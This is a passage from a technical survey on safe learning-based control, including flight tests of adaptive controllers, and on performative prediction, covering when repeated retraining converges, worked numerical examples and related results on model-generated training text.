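| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, during or after training, and shielding added at most 15% to the running time. Adapting the shield recovered much or all of the performance lost with a fixed one. However, the simulated environments satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes supports the proofs and the software but does not show that a real railway would satisfy the same assumptions.

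The risk also accumulates over repeated use. Most of these experiments allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the probability of at least one failure is at most one in a thousand, but over ten million the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) avoid assumptions about the form of the dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state, measure its errors on separate data, and use those errors to calculate where the system could go over a fixed number of steps. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to one fixed controller. A learning update changes the controller and therefore the states it visits, so the old error measurements may not represent the new states. An operator therefore has to repeat the measurements after each update.

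### Flight tests of online learning

NASA and Boeing ran the Intelligent Flight Control System programme from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two phases. In the first, neural networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls, and from 2003 they updated those estimates in flight, but the flight controls never made full use of the results. In the second, which had test flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that learned online added corrections to the control commands.

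The network notably improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. In tests of control-surface faults, the outcomes ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's own corrections sustain the motion. The pilot and the controller both adapt during flight, and a stability proof for the controller alone does not cover their interaction.

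The engineers changed the network's inputs to reduce excessive correlation and high gain, made its weights decay, and added dead zones to the update law. Weight decay and dead zones are the standard fixes for parameter drift. According to Emami and colleagues, the 2009 findings showed significant improvement. In a successor project, NASA aimed for simpler adaptive controllers and gave more attention to verification.

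NASA's Learn-to-Fly project aimed to replace much of the usual cycle of wind-tunnel tests and redesign with an aircraft that learns its own aerodynamics in flight. *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* describes flights in Virginia with a modified commercial model aeroplane and four gliders, two of them with unconventional shapes. In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues developed two control methods that adapt to the aerodynamic model as the aircraft identifies it.

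In later flights of an uncrewed aeroplane called E1, Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan used an L1 controller to keep the aircraft stable while it learned. The aircraft added small oscillations to the movements of its control surfaces to excite the dynamics. In simulation, the team found that the aerodynamics were harder to identify when the controller suppressed disturbances too well, so probing and caution conflicted.

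In the hardest tests, a feedback loop moved one set of control surfaces to make the aircraft unstable. Neither the controller nor the learned model had any information about this loop. In the first such flight, the autopilot started with a model of a stable aircraft, stabilised the real one and followed its route. The team repeated this several times by switching the autonomous mode off and on. In the other two destabilised flights, one more unstable in pitch and one unstable in roll, the controller's target behaviour settled within a few seconds after learning started.

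The flights did not satisfy the conditions of the stability proof. Each model update changed the behaviour that the controller aimed for, so the system switched between settings like the matrix pair in the first section. The proof allows the Lyapunov function to jump by a factor of up to 4.5 at each switch and then has it decay at a rate of 0.7 per second, so it requires at least 2.15 seconds between switches. The aircraft updated its model every 0.2 seconds, and at that rate the proof's bound on the function grows by a factor of about 3.9 per update.

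Snyder and colleagues suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary and that it matters less because the switching soon stopped. Both explanations are plausible, but the flights are still only a few successful trials. The safety guarantee during the flights came from a human pilot who could take over at any time.

### What the guarantees require

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) requires only one control setting that is known to be safe, but states that safe learning cannot begin without it. The method also needs a known way to reset the system. For the regulator with a in [0, 5], a gain of 5 is a safe start. For the wider range in the last section, where no cap on the gain worked, no starting gain is safe either, so the controller could not safely collect the data that would solve the problem.

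The filter needs a safe set that the controller can measure. If a sensor reads x with an error of up to 0.2, the filter has to keep the reading within 1.8 to keep x within 2. Some quantities have no such sensor, such as the users' opinions that were harmed in the first section's example. A recommender platform records clicks, and a barrier function written in terms of clicks would not guarantee that opinions stay within safe limits.

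Data alone cannot confirm that an uncertainty set contains the real system, because an unknown function may have a narrow spike between any two measured points. Every method therefore takes some limit from outside the data. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest overestimating the limit when it is uncertain, which preserves safety but slows exploration. Feng and colleagues object that Gaussian-process methods rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. Their shields instead use physical limits, such as how sharply a track's slope can change, which an engineer can check against a survey.

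Physical equations can also become wrong during operation. The braking example treats the train's response to its brakes as constant. The shield never widens a bound it has tightened, so if it tightens its bounds on dry rails and the rails then become wet, the true braking rate may fall below the guaranteed one. In the experiments with varied tracks, the shield resets to wide bounds at the start of each episode. On a real railway, resetting before each journey would stop an outdated bound from carrying over to the next one, but the train could still overrun its stopping point before the reset.

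## When repeated retraining settles down

People react to predictions about themselves, unlike trains and aircraft. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded the study of performative prediction with a 2020 paper. They give the example of a bank that estimates each applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants more interest. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk.

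Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and for each percentage point of predicted risk the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the default rate by 0.4 points. If the bank predicts 6%, it observes 8.4%. It retrains, predicts 8.4% and observes 9.4%, and with further retraining the prediction approaches 10%. At 10%, the prediction matches the observed default rate, so retraining no longer changes it.

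Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, a continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

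This proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors will find it. Performative prediction studies when retraining finds it, for models that make a separate prediction for each person and may be unable to fit the data perfectly.

### The distribution map

The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Each data point z contains a person's features and outcome, so the map covers both applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score and borrowers who default because of the score.

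The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters change:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance on the left is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the bank example, ε is 0.4.

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, so a developer can check stability by refitting the model to current data. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces once deployed. Optimality is harder to check because a developer generally cannot tell from current data how people would respond to a different model.

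### Why retraining converges

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on data point z. The smoothness L is the highest rate at which the gradient of the loss with respect to θ can change as z changes. The curvature m is the lowest rate at which this gradient grows with distance from the minimum. If m is above zero, the loss is *strongly convex*, like a bowl with no flat parts.

Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on the data produced under θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

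|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εL/m) |θ − θ′|

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and θ′.

1. The two data distributions differ by at most ε|θ − θ′|.
2. For any fixed model, the average gradient of the loss therefore differs between the two distributions by at most εL|θ − θ′|.
3. The average gradient at G(θ′) is zero on the data from θ′, because G(θ′) is the best fit to those data. On the data from θ, it is then at most εL|θ − θ′|.
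4. On the data from θ, the gradient grows by at least m per unit of distance from G(θ). So G(θ′) can be at most (εL/m)|θ − θ′| away from G(θ).

If εL/m is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold. At a ratio of 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

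Changing the units of the parameters does not help retraining settle down. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out that rescaling can make ε smaller, but it also changes L and m in a way that leaves εL/m the same.

### What happens without the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In their examples, the model is a single number θ, and deploying it fully determines the outcome y.

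| Missing assumption | Loss | Outcome y | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Lyθ, for θ between −1 and 1 | εθ | Alternates between −1 and 1 |
| Smoothness | C max(−1, yθ) + (m/2)(θ − 1)², with C large | εθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| εL/m below 1 | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ, with ε at least 1 | Grows without limit, unless it starts at the stable point |
| Any finite sensitivity | (y − θ)², for θ between 0 and 1 | 1 if θ is below ½, otherwise 0 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

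The first two failures can occur however weak the feedback is. A linear loss has no curvature, so if the data give it even a slight slope, the best fit is at one end of the allowed range. Deploying that model shifts the data and reverses the slope, so the next best fit is at the opposite end. In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity mostly makes training faster, but here the convergence of repeated retraining depends on it.

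A developer can add curvature by penalising large parameters. With a penalty of (m/2)θ², each round in the first example multiplies θ by −εL/m, so retraining settles at θ = 0 whenever εL/m is below 1. In general, the penalty also changes which model retraining settles on.

The threshold example could describe a clinic that treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least one half, with a treatment that always works. If the model predicts illness, the clinic treats the patients and nobody falls ill. The retrained model then predicts no illness, so the clinic treats nobody and everyone falls ill. Each newly deployed model has the maximum loss, 1. A model that always predicted ½ would have a loss of 0.25, but retraining never produces it. This example has no performatively stable model.

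### Three answers for a biased coin

Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not have the lowest loss. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature x is either 1 or −1, and a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx. The model predicts ½ + θx, so predicting a higher chance of heads makes heads more likely. The loss is the squared error.

Each round of retraining changes θ to μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model that ignores feedback has θ = 0.2. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The average loss on the data a model itself produces is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

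| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads at x = 1 | Actual chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts the coin's behaviour exactly. The optimum is overconfident by almost seven percentage points, yet has a lower loss because its extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces the loss by predicting the coin more accurately, from steering, which reduces it by making the coin more predictable. Moving from the stable model to the optimum raises the loss by 0.007 on the old data, but steering the coin lowers it by 0.011. If the model were predicting a person's behaviour instead of a coin's, whether steering is acceptable would be a separate question.

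If a developer deployed the optimum and then retrained repeatedly, θ would fall first to 0.267 and then towards 0.25. This is because each retraining fits the model to the current data without accounting for how the new model would change them.

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable model and any optimum by 2εK/m, where K is the most that the loss can change per unit change in a data point. For the coin, with θ limited to values that give valid probabilities, K is 1 and m is 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual gap is 0.083. Retraining therefore ends close to the optimum when feedback is weak. The bound does not guarantee that either model is good for the people it affects, because both are defined using only the developer's loss.

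### A simulation of credit scoring

To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues combined real credit records with simulated reactions by applicants. They took 18,357 records from a public Kaggle dataset, about 45% from people who had defaulted, and scored applicants using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans.

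Each simulated applicant wants a lower risk score but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of any change. The best response is to move each of the three features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the score. The changes do not affect who defaults, so the simulation represents people gaming the score, not the interest-rate loop in the bank example.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. In a version with only two features, the models oscillated around the stable point instead of approaching it.

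Retraining converged in simulation at much larger values of ε than the theorem covers. The penalty gives a curvature m of about 0.054, and L is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below about 0.027. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 met this condition. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj ran an extended version of the simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* and found that retraining still converged at ε = 25. A developer whose system fails the condition therefore cannot conclude that retraining will diverge.

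They also found that accuracy became high long before the parameters stopped moving, except at the highest sensitivity they tried. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether retraining has converged, just as small errors did not show that an adaptive controller's gains had stopped drifting.

The simulation does not show how strongly real applicants would react. The researchers chose the strength of the reaction, ε, themselves, and the simulated applicants know the model's weights and respond perfectly.

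### Smaller updates, limited data and old data

The theorem assumes that the developer fits a new model completely after each deployment and has unlimited data. Many systems instead take small gradient steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why these can still converge. At a distance r from the stable model, feedback changes the gradient by at most εLr. Without that change, the gradient would be at least mr in size and would lead towards the stable model. If εL is smaller than m, feedback cannot reverse that direction, so sufficiently small steps converge.

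Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that εL/m = 1 is also the exact limit for gradient steps. At or above it, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever the step sizes. Smaller steps do not raise this limit because, as in the section on slow learning, they cannot stabilise self-reinforcing feedback above 1.

Limited data make the original guarantee much weaker. The finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the number of features, and ε must be below half the usual limit. For ten features and one outcome, making the relevant error ten times smaller multiplies the required sample size by 10¹¹. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing gradient steps directly. They prove convergence even if the developer collects only one data point between deployments, and the squared error falls in inverse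 proportion to the number of deployments.

A developer can also collect more data between deployments and deploy less often. Ignoring constants, their results imply that reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 100 deployments with one data point each, or 10 deployments with about 600 data points in total. In their experiments, frequent deployment worked better when feedback was weak, and less frequent deployment when it was strong. Deploying less often also suits organisations for which releasing a model is expensive. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

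Another option is to keep data from earlier rounds. In the first section, drivers' delays were 10 − 1.5θ minutes, and retraining on the latest delay diverged. If the service instead averages the last two delays, its forecasts are 5, 2.5, 4.4, 4.8, 3.1, 4.1 and eventually settle at 4. With self-reinforcing feedback of 1.2, the same averaging still diverges, by about 13% a round, because both delays are off in the same direction.

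Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that, for a class of problems in which the data respond to the model's predictions, averaging the last two rounds raises the limit on their version of the convergence ratio from 1 to about 1.155. They also show that, under the original assumptions, no weighting of past datasets can guarantee improving the rate εL/m by more than a factor of two. In their credit-scoring test, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused. Longer histories helped less and needed more memory and computing time.

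### Environments with memory

The distribution map does not depend on earlier models. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the new model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a decision process in which the data distribution is the state and deploying a model is the action. This restores the state equation of the coupled system.

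Memory makes the condition for convergence stricter. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges when ε(1 + L/m) is below 1, where the next distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in either the current distribution or the model. For squared error, where L and m are equal, ε must be below ½, compared with 1 without memory.

They use a simple example to show that this limit is necessary. The next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the last outcome, and retraining sets θ equal to y. With ε = 0.6, the next outcome is 1 + 1.2y, so each change is 20% larger than the one before. Without the memory term εy, retraining would converge.

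Waiting for the environment to settle before retraining does not help here. If the developer keeps θ fixed, the outcome eventually settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so a one-unit change in θ moves the outcome by 1.5 in the long run. After one round, it has moved the outcome by only 0.6. A developer who measured feedback soon after each release would therefore get a value that looks safe, even though the system diverges.

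People may also learn about a new model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of applicants, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Retraining every round converged in less time, but retraining only after all three groups had caught up usually needed fewer retrainings. At ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds with retraining every round, and 2.1% more with delayed retraining. The difference disappeared as the model settled.

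The data may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, the convergence ratio falls to (1 − α)εL/m. When α = 0.3, a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.84, so retraining moves towards the current stable model. But outside changes also move the stable model. If it moves by one unit every round, a ratio of 0.84 guarantees only that the deployed model ends up within 6.25 units of it.

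### Neural networks and threshold decisions

Deep neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumption that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but a network's loss can have several equally good ones because, for example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the predictions.

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, even when it is not in the parameters. This distance also suits many applications better, because people usually react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters.

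In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how much the data change with the model, measured by the χ² divergence. This divergence is infinite if one model produces data in a region where another produces none. In the credit simulation above, applicants move to new feature values that depend on the model, so the guarantee does not apply. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance cannot replace the χ² divergence, because retraining may then oscillate for ever, however low the sensitivity.

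One test of this approach used credit data and a small two-layer network. The simulated bank rejects an applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the predicted risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant then takes on the changeable features of another applicant chosen at random. If the network can closely approximate the ideal predictions, the theorem guarantees convergence to a small region around a stable model when δ is above 0.67. Retraining settled down in the runs with δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as predicted.

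At δ = 0.9, though, the bank rejects each applicant with at least 90% probability, whatever the network predicts. The guarantee therefore covers cases where the network has little influence over who reapplies. It also assumes each retraining finds the best possible network, whereas the experiment ran gradient descent until the loss stopped improving.

A different problem arises when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk, or schools offer help to every student below a certain score. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* argues that such threshold rules make the distribution map discontinuous, and calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

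The jump is clearest when many people have the same score, as in the clinic example. If a large population's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new model that raises every score by 0.01 changes the treatment of only about 1% of patients, so the data as a whole may shift gradually. Sensitivity is then finite, but it can still be high if many patients have scores near the threshold or if treatment has a large effect.

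*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard convergence results apply when a model's influence on its data is small. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when the map from models to data distributions is discontinuous, no single stable model may exist, although a random mixture of models can still be stable.

Even where the theorem might apply, a developer has to know ε, a limit that has to hold for all possible models, including those nobody has deployed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly to the model or to its own past.

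## Retraining when the model strongly influences its data

The convergence theorem in the last section covers weak feedback, but measurements suggest that feedback can be strong in practice. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months and about 57,000 queries, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined the move with advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%.

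A ranking model that learns from clicks learns partly from its own earlier rankings, because a result's position affects how often people click it. The model's influence can also be abrupt, because a tiny change in the scores of two nearly equal results can swap their places. The effect of position is smaller for search advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses earlier data to show that the top slot gets 4.8 more clicks per 1,000 showings than the second, an increase of 21%.

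The evidence from education is weaker. Wisconsin's schools receive a dropout risk score for each student, and the state recommends that they look first at students labelled high-risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students just above and just below the threshold for that label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites this study as showing a jump in outcomes at the threshold, but the interval includes zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites a study by Chyn, Gold and Hastings as an example of such a jump in medicine.

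### Finding a stable model can be hard

When feedback is strong, a developer might look for a stable model with a cleverer method than plain retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A solution exists, but there is probably no algorithm that finds one efficiently in every case.

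The difficulty starts just past the weak-feedback limit of εL/m = 1. When the goal is a model within 0.001 of stability, the hard cases include ratios of about 1.07. They also include problems with squared error and data that respond linearly to the parameters. Linear equations are easy to solve, so the difficulty must come from requiring each parameter to stay between 0 and 1. In a stable model, each parameter may be at 0, at 1 or in between, so twenty parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations. When feedback is strong, changing one parameter can change where the others should be.

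These are worst-case results, and a particular system may have structure that makes the search easy. A developer could also increase the penalty on large parameters until εL/m falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

### Hardt's stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026), Moritz Hardt works out what a penalty does when the data have a simple structure. Suppose a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. If f is the deployed prediction for a video, the video's average watch time is s + bf, where b is the feedback strength and s is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model.

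The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For a new prediction a, the average of this quantity is

(a − s − bf)² + δa² + a constant

Setting the derivative to zero gives a − s − bf + δa = 0, so the update is

f(t+1) = (s + b f(t)) / (1 + δ)

The calculation is separate for each video, so it still holds if the model changes how often each video appears, as long as none disappears from the data. The fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when |b| is below 1 + δ.

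With s = 1, b = 1.5 and a first prediction of 0, retraining gives:

| Penalty δ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.1 | −2, and predictions move away from it |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 2, and predictions converge to it |

The penalty stops the divergence, which slower updates could only delay, but it makes the predictions too low. At the fixed point of 2, the actual watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, twice the prediction. In general, the outcome is (1 + δ) times the prediction. If the platform removed the penalty, the predictions would start to grow again.

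However, the penalty preserves the ranking. A second video with s = 2 gets a prediction of 4, so the video with the stronger signal still ranks first. Without the penalty, the fixed points are −2 and −4, which reverse the order. Watch time can't be negative, so the linear formula would fail before a real platform reached these values. But the example shows that when b exceeds 1, a performatively stable model can predict perfectly and still rank the videos backwards.

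The ranking may be wrong if feedback differs between videos. Suppose video A has s = 1 and b = 1.5, while video B has s = 1.2 and b = 0.5. With a penalty of δ = 1, their predictions settle at 2 and 0.8, so A ranks first despite its weaker signal. B ranks first only if the penalty exceeds 5.5, which makes the predictions less than a sixth of the actual watch times.

Hardt suggests that if a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. With b = 0.9, an error in the first model takes 44 rounds to shrink to 1% of its original size, which is nearly four years of monthly retraining. The stable signal s may also include things other than quality, such as the clicks a misleading thumbnail attracts wherever it appears.

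When only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all predictions after each round so that their overall size stays at 1. Hardt proves that, for any positive b that is the same for every item, the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. If the stable signal also has size 1 and b = 1.5, predictions that start at 90 degrees to it come within 9 degrees of it after five rounds. Unlike the penalty, rescaling does not require an upper limit on b.

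### Measuring the feedback

Hardt also shows how to measure b from three successive models. Without a penalty, each change in the predictions is b times the previous one. If the predictions are 0, 1 and 1.8, the changes are 1 and 0.8, so b = 0.8. The first update then gives s = 1, and the stable prediction is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A developer can deploy this prediction immediately, while ordinary retraining would take 21 rounds to get within 1% of it.

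With a penalty, b is the ratio of the two changes multiplied by (1 + δ). The method also works when retraining diverges. In the video example, the unpenalised predictions of 0, 1 and 2.5 change by 1 and then by 1.5, so b = 1.5.

The estimate fails if the environment also drifts, because any change in s adds to the change in the predictions. Suppose b is still 0.8, but s rises from 1 to 1.3 between the two updates because a holiday gives people more time to watch. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 2.1, so the estimate of b is 1.1. The developer would wrongly conclude that retraining diverges and calculate a stable prediction of −10. If s falls to 0.7 instead, the estimate is 0.5. Even with no feedback (b = 0), if s rises by 0.3 every round, successive changes in the predictions are equal and the estimate is 1.

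A randomised comparison avoids this problem. If the platform deploys a prediction of 1 to one random group and a prediction of 2 to another at the same time, the holiday affects both groups equally, and the difference between their outcomes is b. The search experiment used randomisation this way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the effect of position on clicks then gives a lower bound on a platform's influence, if users do not affect one another. Drivers on the same roads do affect one another, so a randomised test of traffic forecasts could give the wrong value. A short test also misses responses that build up over several rounds.

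### Detecting performative drift

A developer may not know whether there is any feedback to measure. Standard drift detectors show that the data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test that deliberately changes the predictions.

1. Divide the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. Predict class 1 and class 0 in alternate bands, whatever the true class of each case.
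2. Swap the predictions after a fixed number of cases, and keep swapping them at regular intervals.
3. Within each interval, measure whether cases with correct predictions become more or less common, and do the same for cases with wrong predictions.
4. Compare the two sets of changes with a statistical test. A clear difference suggests that the predictions influence which cases arrive.

If approving a loan attracts more applicants with similar incomes, for example, applications should increase in whichever bands currently get approvals.

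In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected strong feedback reliably when the intervals were long enough. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although the statistical test used a 1% significance level. The standard detector ADWIN, which monitors the data, was better than the new test at detecting feedback from the deployed classifier, but it could not distinguish feedback from other drift. DDM, another standard detector, monitors the error rate. It missed the feedback in every scenario, because self-fulfilling predictions need not increase errors.

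The new test requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable for loans or medical care. The test detected nothing in a credit-card dataset where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. It also has to run before the feedback loop settles, because a model that has already shaped its data causes no further change. For this reason, the detection rate fell noticeably when an ordinary threshold classifier handled only a quarter of the cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they tested the method only on synthetic streams and on real records with simulated feedback.

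### Randomising over several models

A penalty can produce a stable point of little use. When the predicted risk is at least one half, the clinic in the last section gives everyone a treatment that always works, so no single model is stable. A penalty above 1 would make retraining settle, but at a prediction below one half, so the clinic would treat nobody and everyone would fall ill.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the developer choose at random among several models for each prediction. They call this random mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

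Suppose the clinic retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach one half. Over time, half the outcomes are illness, so no fixed prediction can have an average loss below 0.25. The clinic's average loss also approaches 0.25, so the mixture of its past models is almost stable. Retraining on only the latest outcome gives a mixture of 0 and 1 with a loss of 1. That mixture is not stable, because always predicting one half would have a lower loss on the same data.

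However, the clinic's treatment decisions have not settled. The clinic treats everyone when the prediction is 0.5 and nobody when it is slightly lower, so everyone falls ill in half of the rounds. A stable mixture guarantees only that the developer cannot reduce the loss on current data by switching to a single model, so behaviour can still fluctuate and patients can still have bad outcomes.

Farina and Perdomo use *no-regret* algorithms, a standard tool of online learning, to prove that stable mixtures exist. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing each model. People who react to a model are a special case of such an adversary, so an equal mixture of all the models from the run is nearly stable, however strongly or abruptly people react.

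*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026) gives a more direct proof. It uses a game in which one player chooses a mixture of models and the other chooses a rival model to beat it. If the first player knew the rival in advance, they could guarantee a tie by deploying the same model. The minimax theorem then implies that some single mixture comes as close as desired to a tie against every rival.

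This argument requires a convex loss and a bounded set of parameters. The paper gives an example without convexity in which some rival beats every mixture by at least 0.25. To see the effect of the bounds, suppose predictions in the video example with s = 1 and b = 1.5 must lie between −10 and 10. At a prediction of 10 the outcome is 16, and the best allowed fit is still 10, so this model is stable with a squared error of 36. Gradient descent from 0 ends there. Only the limit on predictions stops the growth in this example, although the February paper says that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops.

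For a general convex loss, the no-regret method's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deployments, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes about a million deployments, ignoring constants. The September paper reduces the number of deployments to about d log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters.

1. Start with a region that contains every possible rival model.
2. Deploy a model from the middle of the region, collect data and estimate the gradient of its loss.
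3. Use the gradient to discard the rivals that cannot beat the deployed model on those data. Because the loss is convex, they all lie on one side of a plane through the deployed model.
4. Repeat until the region is so small that no rival could beat all the deployed models by more than the allowed error.
5. Calculate how often to use each deployed model, so that no rival beats the mixture on average. This step needs no further deployments.

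Each cut removes at least a fixed share of the region. Shrinking the region's width by a given factor in all d dimensions shrinks its volume by that factor to the power d, so the number of cuts grows in proportion to d. With ten parameters and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 100 deployments, again ignoring constants. With a million parameters and an error of 0.01, it gives several million, while the no-regret method needs about 10,000. The new algorithm therefore suits small models that need high accuracy. In that setting, no method can use far fewer deployments in the worst case.

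If feedback is weak enough that εL/m is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model. This includes a ratio of exactly 1, which the convergence theorem for retraining does not cover.

The September algorithm also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. The February paper extends the no-regret result to environments with memory, but guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arrived. This guarantee is weaker because a different model might have led to different data.

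### Training on model-generated text

Language models create a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Research in 2023 and 2024 raised concern that repeating this process could cause *model collapse*. Hardt cites work by Shumailov et al., Alemohammad et al. and Dohmatob et al., who found that models could lose part of the original range of text or degrade in other ways.

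A model retrained on its own output can lose rare words, partly because the training sample is limited. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, a new model that copies the sample's word frequencies will never produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on the new model's output.

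Other work from 2024, by Bertrand and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that real data could stabilise the loop. Hardt's analysis explains this with the same equation as for the videos. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text. If P* gives the probabilities of the next word in real text and P(t) gives the model's, then retraining gives

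P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)
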